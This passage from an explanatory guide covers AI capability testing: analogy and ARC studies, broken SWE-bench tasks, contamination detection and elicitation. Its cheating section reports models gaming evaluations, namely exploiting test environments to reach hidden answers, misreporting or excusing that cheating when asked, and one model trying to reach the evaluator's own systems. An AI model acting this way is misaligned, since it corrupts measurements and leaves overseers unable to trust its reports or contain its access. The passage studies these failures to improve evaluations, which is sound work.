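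Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, combined both kinds of change to test how models apply rules. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent disturbance by unruly pets. A customer with an unruly dog violates both the text of the rule and its purpose. A blind man with a trained guide dog violates only the text, and a customer with a naughty monkey violates only the purpose. Models and people rated how far they agreed that each customer had broken the rule. A model that only looked for the word "dog" would rate the first two customers the same and judge that the customer with the monkey had not broken the rule.

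All four models in the first experiment responded to both text and purpose, as the 115 human participants did. The researchers had written new versions of the stories after the models' training data ended, with a squawking parrot in place of the monkey. People gave the text of the rule slightly less weight in the new stories, which nobody had predicted, and all four models shifted in the same direction. Memorised answers to the old stories could hardly explain this shift. But the new stories closely follow the old ones, so a model could still have relied on their similarity to examples it had seen.

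Nunes and colleagues also told models to answer under time pressure and compared the results with existing data on how people respond to such instructions. The instruction should affect people but not models, because hurrying reduces a person's capacity to think, while being told to hurry takes no computation away from a model. Some models were unaffected, while others, mostly smaller ones, shifted their judgments as people do. These shifts depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, whereas the effects of text and purpose did not. Matching human answers can therefore be a sign of imitation, and a competent model may sometimes need to answer differently from people.

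### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

Another explanation, "approximate retrieval", in which a model pieces together an answer from similar problems in its training data, is harder to rule out. Rewording a problem doesn't remove the similarity, so testers keep the task but change a rule it normally depends on, for example by asking for sums in base 9 instead of base 10. These items are called counterfactual tasks, and the longest argument about them concerns strings of letters.

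If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*, replacing the last letter with the one after it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised puzzles like this one to study analogy in a simple setting. Webb and colleagues gave them to GPT-3 and to 57 students, and GPT-3 did better overall. Problems that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for GPT-3. In a 2023 journal paper, Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model without direct training for it.

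Replicating a result doesn't show which explanation of it is correct. For instance, de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli's *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) replicated the digit-matrix effects in an open model, Mixtral, but a model that relied on similar training problems could have shown the same effects. In their *Response* (2023), Hodel and West tried to distinguish between the explanations by rearranging the alphabet. They also tested people, mainly to check that the new problems were valid.

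Lewis and Mitchell did this on a larger scale. They made 28 alphabets by shuffling between 2 and 20 letters, and others entirely from symbols, and printed the alphabet at the top of each problem. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across the alphabets and did about equally well on each. GPT-3 averaged 49% and GPT-4 45%, and the models' accuracy fell as the alphabets became stranger, and fell most with symbols. On the most complex problems, people and models did badly with every alphabet, so those results do little to settle the dispute.

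Webb's team replied that the altered alphabets had also added a second task. Take this problem from the 2024 preprint of the reply, which uses a shuffled alphabet that includes the runs *k w b f z t* and *q a h v g m*:

*q a h v* → *q a h m*; *k w b f* → ?

The solver has to find *v* and *m* in the list and work out that *m* comes two places later. The letter two places after *f* is *t*, so the answer is *k w b t*. A solver who understood the analogy could still fail by miscounting, and language models of that time were bad at counting.

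Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the problems, but with code it did about as well as people. The same system scored 22.5% when told not to run code, so the improvement came from the code and not from some other difference between the set-ups. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for the distance between two letters in the new alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

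Their analysis of the errors supports the same conclusion. In one problem, *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, but a solver could also conclude that the second and fourth letters swap places. Of the errors made by GPT-4 with code, 38% followed a valid alternative rule like this one, compared with 39% of people's errors in earlier work. The problems could have leaked into GPT-4's training data, so the preprint also reports a test with a fresh alphabet, on which GPT-4 with code did equally well.

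This reply shows that the failures on altered alphabets are weak evidence against analogical reasoning. It less clearly shows that GPT-4 can reason by analogy about unfamiliar material, because once the code has replaced the letters with their positions, the problem is about ordinary numbers, which are familiar. Webb and colleagues accept this but point out that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 did so without being told to.

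In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) made counting easier by using simple problems that involve moving at most two places. They tested adults, children aged 7 to 9, and four models from 2024 on problems using the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
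| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

They also tested the extra step by itself, asking the models which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its analogies got worse, so trouble finding neighbours can't be the whole explanation for that model. Llama's scores fell on both tests, as Webb's account would predict. But the models had to answer in at most ten tokens, which left no room to write out any steps. The results therefore apply only to immediate answers, and later models that reason first might do much better.

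Scoring each letter separately can also help locate a difficulty. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that a Gemma model, after two examples of a rule that moves the first letter back one place in the alphabet, got that letter right only 23.6% of the time but got the unchanged last letter right every time. The test used the ordinary alphabet, so an unfamiliar alphabet can't have caused the errors.

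More recent models can still be misled when a task resembles something familiar. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes two 2026 models playing games whose rules they had to discover. The models repeatedly explained the rules by comparing them to games such as Tetris and Frogger, then wasted moves on actions that would make sense only in those games. One model treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout.

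### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

When two rules would give the same answer to every item in a test, a tester can ask the model to state its rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with the second grid in each pair a transformed version of the first. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid.

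François Chollet designed ARC to measure humanlike fluid intelligence, using basic concepts such as objects, numbers and simple geometry. OpenAI's o3 scored as high as 88% on ARC before its release. Beger and colleagues wanted to know whether models like o3 solved the puzzles with those concepts, so they used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 tasks built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They asked the models for the rule as well as the finished grid.

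The models received the grids either as images or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 standing for each colour. At medium reasoning effort and without tools, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right from text and 5.6% from images. People, who saw images, got 73%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.0% from text and 4.2% from images, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.2% and 5.2%. A grid counted as right only if every cell was right and the format was exactly as requested. Allowing other formats would have raised Claude's text score to 72.5% but made little difference to the other two.

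The researchers then graded the rules by hand. A rule was "correct-intended" if it worked on the examples and used the concept the puzzle's designers intended. It was "correct-unintended" if it worked on the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't work on them. One person graded each rule and another reviewed it. When four graders independently classified a sample of 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed about 85% of the time on average, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

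In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. A human participant and Claude both stated this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that encodes each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fit the examples by coincidence, so it was correct-unintended, but it gave the wrong answer on the new grid. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which did not fit the examples.

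Combining the grades with the scores shows how far accuracy was from the share of tasks on which o3 found the intended rule:

| o3, medium effort | Grid right | Intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no tools | 77.1% | about 55% |
| Text, with Python | 75.6% | about 57% |
| Images, no tools | 5.6% | about 30% |
| Images, with Python | 29.2% | 40.0% |

When the grids were given as text, with digits representing colours, accuracy overstated o3's grasp of the concepts because digits have an order that colours lack, and a model can look for patterns in it. In one "above and below" task, a cell of the wrong colour happened to have a higher digit than its surroundings in both examples, so o3 wrote a rule about "the largest colour". Rules like this often gave the right grid. With Python available, about 27% of o3's correct text grids came with a rule that was unintended or incorrect.

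When the puzzles were presented as images, most errors came from the steps before and after finding the rule. The models misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or translated colours into the wrong digits, and a single wrong cell was enough to fail. When the models could use Python, the researchers found visual errors of this kind in 49% of o3's image tasks and 77% of Gemini's. Python helped o3 because the model could use it to run image-processing software on the picture. Because of these visual errors, o3's low score is a poor measure of whether it can recognise the concept in a puzzle, though it is still a fair measure of whether o3 can complete these puzzles from images.

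The comparison with people is less secure. Only about 7% of people's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, but the researchers could not classify the rules for another 19%, so the true figure could be as high as 26%. They had no human rules for incorrect grids. Nobody has tested whether people would also use number patterns if they saw digits instead of colours. Digits can't explain the whole difference, though, because about 30% of the grids o3 got right from images also came with an unintended or incorrect rule.

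### Does a stated rule show how the model got its answer?

A model could reach its answer in one way and then describe another. Nunes and colleagues think asking a model to explain its own abilities is bound to mislead, since even people have little insight into how their minds work. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule a model stated matched the grid it produced. They matched in more than 90% of cases for all three models, in both text and images, and in 98% of cases for o3 in text.

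A match between the grid and the stated rule proves little when the grid is right, because the intended rule and an unintended one may both produce it. Wrong grids are more informative. o3, working from text with Python, gave a correct-unintended rule for about half of its 117 wrong grids. Given the 98% match, most of those grids must have contained the mistake that the stated rule leads to. If o3 had used the intended rule and made up the stated one afterwards, these grids should have been right.

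Each rule is still evidence about only one attempt. The researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times on each model. The overall scores were stable, but a rule received the same grade in all three runs only 54 to 56% of the time. A tester therefore needs several runs of a task to learn how a model usually solves it.

The better check is to treat the stated rule as a hypothesis and change something it depends on. If models use the order of the digits, replacing the digits with symbols should lower their accuracy. Beger and colleagues tried this with a later model, GPT-5.2, on the original ARC puzzles. Its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They suspect that training on ARC tasks had fitted the model to the usual digits. That is plausible, but symbols such as "~" and "^" may also be harder for a model to process in a grid. Keeping the digits but changing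 which colour each one stands for would help separate the two explanations. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the puzzles without digits, so number patterns can account for only part of its success.

### When an unhumanlike method still counts

An "unintended" rule differs from what the designers had in mind, which is not necessarily a fault. As Millière and Rathkopf argue about addition, a general method counts as competence even if people don't use it. Beger and colleagues agree that unhumanlike reasoning can be useful, for instance in finding new patterns in protein sequences, but their conclusion is about humanlike abstraction, which ARC was meant to measure. Someone who only wants the puzzles solved mainly needs to know whether the unintended rules keep working on new cases.

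The study's figures suggest that many unintended rules that fit the examples don't produce the right grid. When o3 worked from text with Python, its grid was right 96% of the time if it stated an intended rule, but only 55% of the time if it stated an unintended rule that fitted all the examples. Some of this gap may exist because harder puzzles produce both odd rules and wrong grids. The gap also depends partly on which continuation the designers decided to count as right, since a few examples never determine a single rule.

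A tester can learn more by building new grids on which the intended rule and the stated rule give different answers. In one ConceptARC task, the solver has to identify the bottom shape in an overlapping stack. Claude's stated rule was to pick the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This works on the examples and on all the test grids, because covering a shape hides some of its cells. A grid in which the bottom shape is mostly uncovered and the shape on top is a thin outline would show whether Claude can tell which one is underneath.

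## Checking the test itself: broken tasks, memorised answers and cheating

A well-designed test item is useless if the scoring program marks correct answers wrong. Faults like this are common in tests of agents, because each task combines written instructions, a working environment and a scoring program, which are often inconsistent with each other. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. An agent should complete a task if and only if it has the capability being tested, and it should get a passing score if and only if it completed the task. An impossible task or a memorised answer violates the first condition, and a faulty scoring program violates the second.

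### Broken tasks

The best-documented faults are in SWE-bench, a widely used programming test. It pairs resolved bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects with the fixes programmers wrote for them. A model gets a report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the bug. Some hidden tests fail on the original code and pass once the bug is gone, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model succeeds only if every test passes.

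In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

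In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests passed only solutions written in a particular way. One task was to make a diagram tool recognise type hints, notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentions, so a working solution with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description left out. One original fix had dealt with three bug reports, but the task description included only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

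The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 found hard, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. If no model could pass those 82 fairly, the highest score possible without cheating or memorised answers would be about 84%, so a leading score of 80.9% left little room to measure further progress.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI in which it had found less contamination. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It went as follows:

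1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the hidden tests and models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish a truly ambiguous instruction from one that the project's own conventions would clear up. OpenAI repeated this several times per task, and a researcher then read the summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
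3. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. Their review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four main kinds, which distort scores in different directions:

| Defect | What goes wrong | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the solution that the prompt doesn't specify | False failure |
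| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits requirements that the hidden tests enforce | False failure |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False failure |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes | False success |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space but whose hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would have failed.

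The two reviews differed most over low-coverage tests. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review in only 4.1%. False successes are easy to overlook because testers have little reason to investigate a pass. Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so neither could find faults in tasks the filter had missed.

The scores show that models passed broken tasks. The top model scored 80.3%, which means it passed 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105. Some of these passes may have come from low-coverage tests or good guesses about unstated requirements. Others may have come from copied solutions. According to The Decoder, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from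 its rankings because some models copied the right solution from the project's change history.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Broken tasks are probably less common in some other areas. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes seven recorded failures, or 4.7%, to broken tasks, including some that relied on search engines that no longer worked. But a benchmark that was sound at its release can deteriorate, and *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) argues that a single round of human review, which SWE-bench Verified had been through, is not enough. As models learn to solve the sound tasks, broken ones make up a growing share of the remaining failures, so a fault rate that hardly mattered for weak models can dominate the results for strong ones.

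### Memorised answers

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It was likely for SWE-bench because the bug reports and fixes were on public websites that AI developers use for training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. One problem required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned this parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

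The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. Outsiders usually can't do this, because most developers of leading models don't publish their data. Even a developer can miss reworded or translated copies by searching only for exact matches. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) therefore calls for methods that don't depend on matching exact text.

A tester who can't see the training data can try to make the model recite the answers. OpenAI automated this by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each SWE-bench Verified problem. GPT-5 was given each problem's description, original fix and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. One model judged how much new detail each response contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact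 details of the description for at least some problems. When given only a problem's identification code, Gemini produced the fix, including the line numbers.

OpenAI's example for Claude is less conclusive. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code from an astronomy library word for word, but the fix had deleted those lines. They were in the public project before then, so Claude could have learned them without seeing the fix.

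A model that can't recite an answer may still have seen it in training and may remember enough to make the problem easier. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that recitation methods often miss contamination, and that developers usually train on each text only once, which leaves little trace of any single item. Even when a model can recite an answer, that doesn't show how much the leak raised its score.

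Statistical methods look for fainter traces. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it was trained on, so a tester can check whether a benchmark looks unusually familiar. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three such methods on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results were correct, and each method had its own weakness:

- LLM Dataset Inference compares the benchmark with similar text that the model has never seen. It worked well when such text was available, but raised false alarms when the two sets of text differed in other ways.
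- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses another model to write the comparison text. Benchmarks contain too little text to train that model properly, so the method usually missed real exposure.
- CoDeC adds one item from the benchmark to the prompt and checks whether this helps the model predict another item. It should help less if the model already knows the benchmark. In practice the method gave similar scores to the parts of a dataset that a model had trained on and the parts that it had not.

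A report of "no contamination found" can therefore mean that the benchmark is clean or that the check was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the approximate number of items a check needs:

n ≈ (2.49 / (α × e))²

Here α is the fraction of items that leaked, and e measures how well the detector separates leaked items from clean ones. To calculate e, divide the difference between the two groups' average detector scores by the standard deviation of the clean items' scores. The formula assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real leak. If 10% of items leaked and e is 0.5, the check needs about 2,500 items, five times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. With 500 items, the same detector could reliably find a leak only if it affected at least 22% of them.

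These numbers are rough. When Shihab and colleagues tried the formula in nine set-ups where it called for small samples, its estimates failed in all nine. The formula also requires examples that the model has definitely seen and others that it definitely hasn't, which an outsider rarely has for a closed model. Still, a tester who reports a clean result should say how large a leak the check could have missed. In Shihab and colleagues' experiments with a small model, exact copies left a stronger trace than paraphrases, so paraphrased leaks are hard to find both by searching the data and by testing the model.

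Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that records of what went into the training data remain the most reliable evidence. Where those records are missing, a tester can write new tasks and keep them private. But *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) points out that an agent can score even on a completely new task without the intended capability.

### Cheating

Cheating means meeting a task's success criterion in a way that the task forbids or was not meant to allow, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. For example, a model might look up a published solution or exploit a bug in the scoring program, and nobody could tell from the score alone that it hadn't done the work.

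Cheating badly affected a well-known measure of AI progress in June 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The measure, METR's 50% time horizon, is the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

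GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. In some runs it exploited weaknesses in the test environment to get at hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
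| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds three times and fails three times without cheating, and cheats on the other four attempts. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 50% if the tester discards the cheating runs, and 70% if the tester counts cheating as success.

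METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This is an accurate measure of capability only if the model would have failed when following the rules. It may understate capability, because a model could take a shortcut on a task that it was able to complete. The method makes more sense as a measure of how often a user would get legitimate work.

Discarding the runs in which a model cheated assumes that the remaining runs are representative. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes likely failures and makes the model look better than it is. It also left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been informative, which helps explain why the upper limit reached 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

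Anyone who counts cheating as success assumes either that the model could have completed the tasks without cheating, or that any way of getting a passing score shows the relevant capability. Finding an answer key may take skill, but it is a different skill from writing the required software.

METR considered none of the three estimates reliable. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had already warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That evidence is less independent than METR's own test. OpenAI also had to approve the published summary, although METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change the conclusions.

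Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks by November. Longer tasks extend the range METR can measure, but testers still have to decide what to do with runs in which the model cheats.

### How often do models cheat, and do they admit it?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. The tests allow hacking only within set limits. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, AISI used a language model to review the full record of each run. All five models it studied attempted to cheat in some of their 475 runs. The Decoder gives the rates:

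| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates count attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed. AISI treats them as lower bounds because the monitoring model could have missed some cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter more than capability alone.

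AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they described the action but said the rules allowed it. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect a real misunderstanding, so unclear rules could be part of the problem.

The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable check. It often did not mention the cheating, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. A tester who only asks the model or reads its reasoning will miss many cases, so AISI combines automated monitoring with manual review of what the model did.

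A broken task can also lead a model to cheat instead of simply failing. AISI set up one task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way to complete it, and eventually used an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but caused no damage.

Telling models to follow the rules reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after a warning, but chance could explain those increases, because the number of runs implies that each model tried each task only once with each prompt.

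More recent models may cheat less, but the rate depends heavily on the test. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that on a Center for AI Safety benchmark, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, while Grok reached 78%. Testers therefore can't rely on a low rate from another benchmark and have to check for cheating in their own.

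### Checks to run on a new test

A tester can find many of these faults before running the model under study. The first step is to give the scoring program some submissions whose correct scores are already known:

- The reference solution should pass. If it fails, the task or its environment is broken.
- A correct solution that works differently should also pass. If it fails, the tests are probably too strict. It helps if the person who writes this solution has not seen the tests.
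- A deliberately incomplete solution should fail. If it passes, the tests check too little.
- An agent that does none of the work should fail, even if it tries to manipulate the score. In *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, Buntz (2026) reports that an agent built for this purpose got perfect or nearly perfect scores on six of eight benchmarks without solving a single task.

The tester should run these checks in the same environment the model will use, because a task that worked on its designer's computer may depend on a website or software version that has changed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* also recommends publishing how often the scoring program rejects correct work.

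A reference solution proves that a task has an answer, but its author may have known things that the instructions leave out. To check that the instructions are sufficient, the tester needs skilled people to attempt the task with the same information and tools as the model. If they all fail, the task may be underspecified or impossible. Some of the puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper on reasoning models, were impossible.

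Human results also give model scores a scale, but the scale can be inaccurate. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. These professionals lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on the project, so METR thinks its times are probably too long. Leaving out failed attempts lowers the average, because it excludes people who would have needed more time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's human times may therefore be good enough to track progress, but claims about the exact length of task a model can handle are less certain.

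To check for contamination, the tester should record when and where each item became public, and compare scores on public items with scores on private items of similar difficulty. An unusually large gap is a reason to investigate, though the private items could also be harder than intended.

Before seeing any results, the tester should write down what the rules allow and how runs that involve cheating will be scored. People then need to review the runs that an automated monitor flags, along with a sample of transcripts from successful runs. If the conclusion changes with the scoring rule, the tester should report the result under each rule, as METR did.

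Evaluators need to repeat these checks as models improve and software changes. When METR (2026) expanded its suite in January, it removed 15 of its 170 tasks and updated another 53. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, opportunities to cheat and scoring errors, and some updates corrected the human time estimates. AI models can make this work cheaper, as they did in OpenAI's audit, but they cannot yet replace people who design tests. When METR asked models to invent AI evaluations for its November update, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

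## Giving the model a fair chance before concluding that it cannot

A model can fail a sound test for reasons unrelated to the capability being tested. Similarly, a young child may fail a test of understanding because the question is confusing, or because the task also requires remembering several things at once. Psychologists who study children call these extra challenges task demands. Hu and Frank (2024) applied the idea to AI in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. In a test of arithmetic, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder. Putting the sum into a story adds a task demand, because the model also has to interpret the story.

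A failure is weak evidence that a model cannot do a task until the tester has removed such obstacles or shown that they make no difference. Trying to get a model's best performance is called elicitation. In helping the model, however, the tester may do the work that the test was supposed to measure.

### Grammatical knowledge that a question can hide

Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. In one test, they used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" to see whether each model could distinguish the grammatical sentence from the ungrammatical one. They measured this directly by checking whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. They also asked the model in a prompt which sentence was more grammatical, 1 or 2, with the sentences in both orders.

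The models generally did better on the direct measure. When asked, models from the Pythia and OLMo families scored about 50%, no better than guessing. A tester who had only asked them would have concluded that they could not tell the sentences apart.

The gap between the two measures was larger in smaller models. Hu and Frank found the same pattern when models had to predict the last word of a passage, and when they had to write the answer to a digit matrix instead of choosing it from a list. In a fourth test, which used trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, the relationship between the gap and model size was not statistically significant. They also tested one model at ten points during its training, and the less demanding tests revealed abilities earlier. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference between a small model and a large one, or make a capability seem to appear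 suddenly at a certain size.

All 13 were base models, trained to continue text but not to answer questions, and Hu and Frank used a single wording for each question. The gap may be much smaller in a chat assistant. Many developers of closed models don't release the probabilities that the direct measure needs. Someone who wants a grammar checker needs a model that can report errors, so the prompted score is the relevant one for that purpose.

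### Instructions, examples and answer format

The easiest step is to check that the model received the whole prompt and returned a whole answer. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that when the research group ran open models through different companies' servers, some servers returned empty or cut-off answers, and one ran gpt-oss at the same reasoning level whichever level the tester requested. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Epoch AI normally avoids counting server errors as wrong answers but did so in this comparison, and a less careful tester could do the same by accident.

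Rewriting the instructions also takes little effort. If a clearer prompt raises the score, some of the earlier failures came from misunderstanding the task. The effect is usually small for recent reasoning models on simple question sets. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond and got averages between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance could explain. Instructions that contain the method start to supply the capability being tested. If the prompt explains how to add column by column and carry, a higher score shows only that the model can follow the procedure, since it may not have known it already.

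Worked examples show a model what kind of answer the tester wants, but they can also teach it how to do the task or give it material to copy. A tester can separate these effects by taking the examples from an unrelated task with the same answer format. If these help as much as examples from the original task, the format was the obstacle.

A strict answer format can cause correct answers to be marked wrong, as happened with some of Claude's grids on ConceptARC. Accepting other formats fixes this without giving the model any help with the problem itself. A list of options can help, because the model no longer has to produce the answer and may find it by elimination. But options don't always make a test easier. Hu and Frank cite work in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing them, possibly because the researchers had designed the wrong options to be tempting.

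### Repeated attempts and longer reasoning

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A high pass@k with a low average score shows that the model can find solutions but does so unreliably.

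Repeated attempts help only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* examined 32 runs of GPT-5 on a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The share of problems solved at least once levelled off below 50%, and all available runs of all models combined had solved 57%. Newer models have since exceeded these figures, but the method is still useful for distinguishing problems a model solves unreliably from those it does not solve in any run.

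Giving a model many attempts can overstate its capability if something other than the model picks out the correct one. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time, so pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is correct, is nearly meaningless for multiple choice. It is more meaningful in programming, where a user could also run tests and keep the version that passes. Even a model that fails 100 times in a row could have a success rate of about 3%.

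A larger reasoning budget gives the model room for more steps without any hint about which steps to take, so if accuracy rises, the old limit was causing failures. But longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews several studies of this effect, including one by Wang and colleagues in which incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought far more often. The length may not have caused the errors, since hard problems tend to produce both long reasoning and wrong answers, but the finding is still a reason to try several budgets instead of only the largest.

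### Tools and scaffolds

A tester can let a tool handle a step that a model does badly, as code did the counting in Webb and colleagues' letter puzzles. If the model then does better, that suggests the step had been holding it back. In a test of counting, though, the same code would have done the task for the model, so the tester has to decide beforehand which steps are part of the capability being tested.

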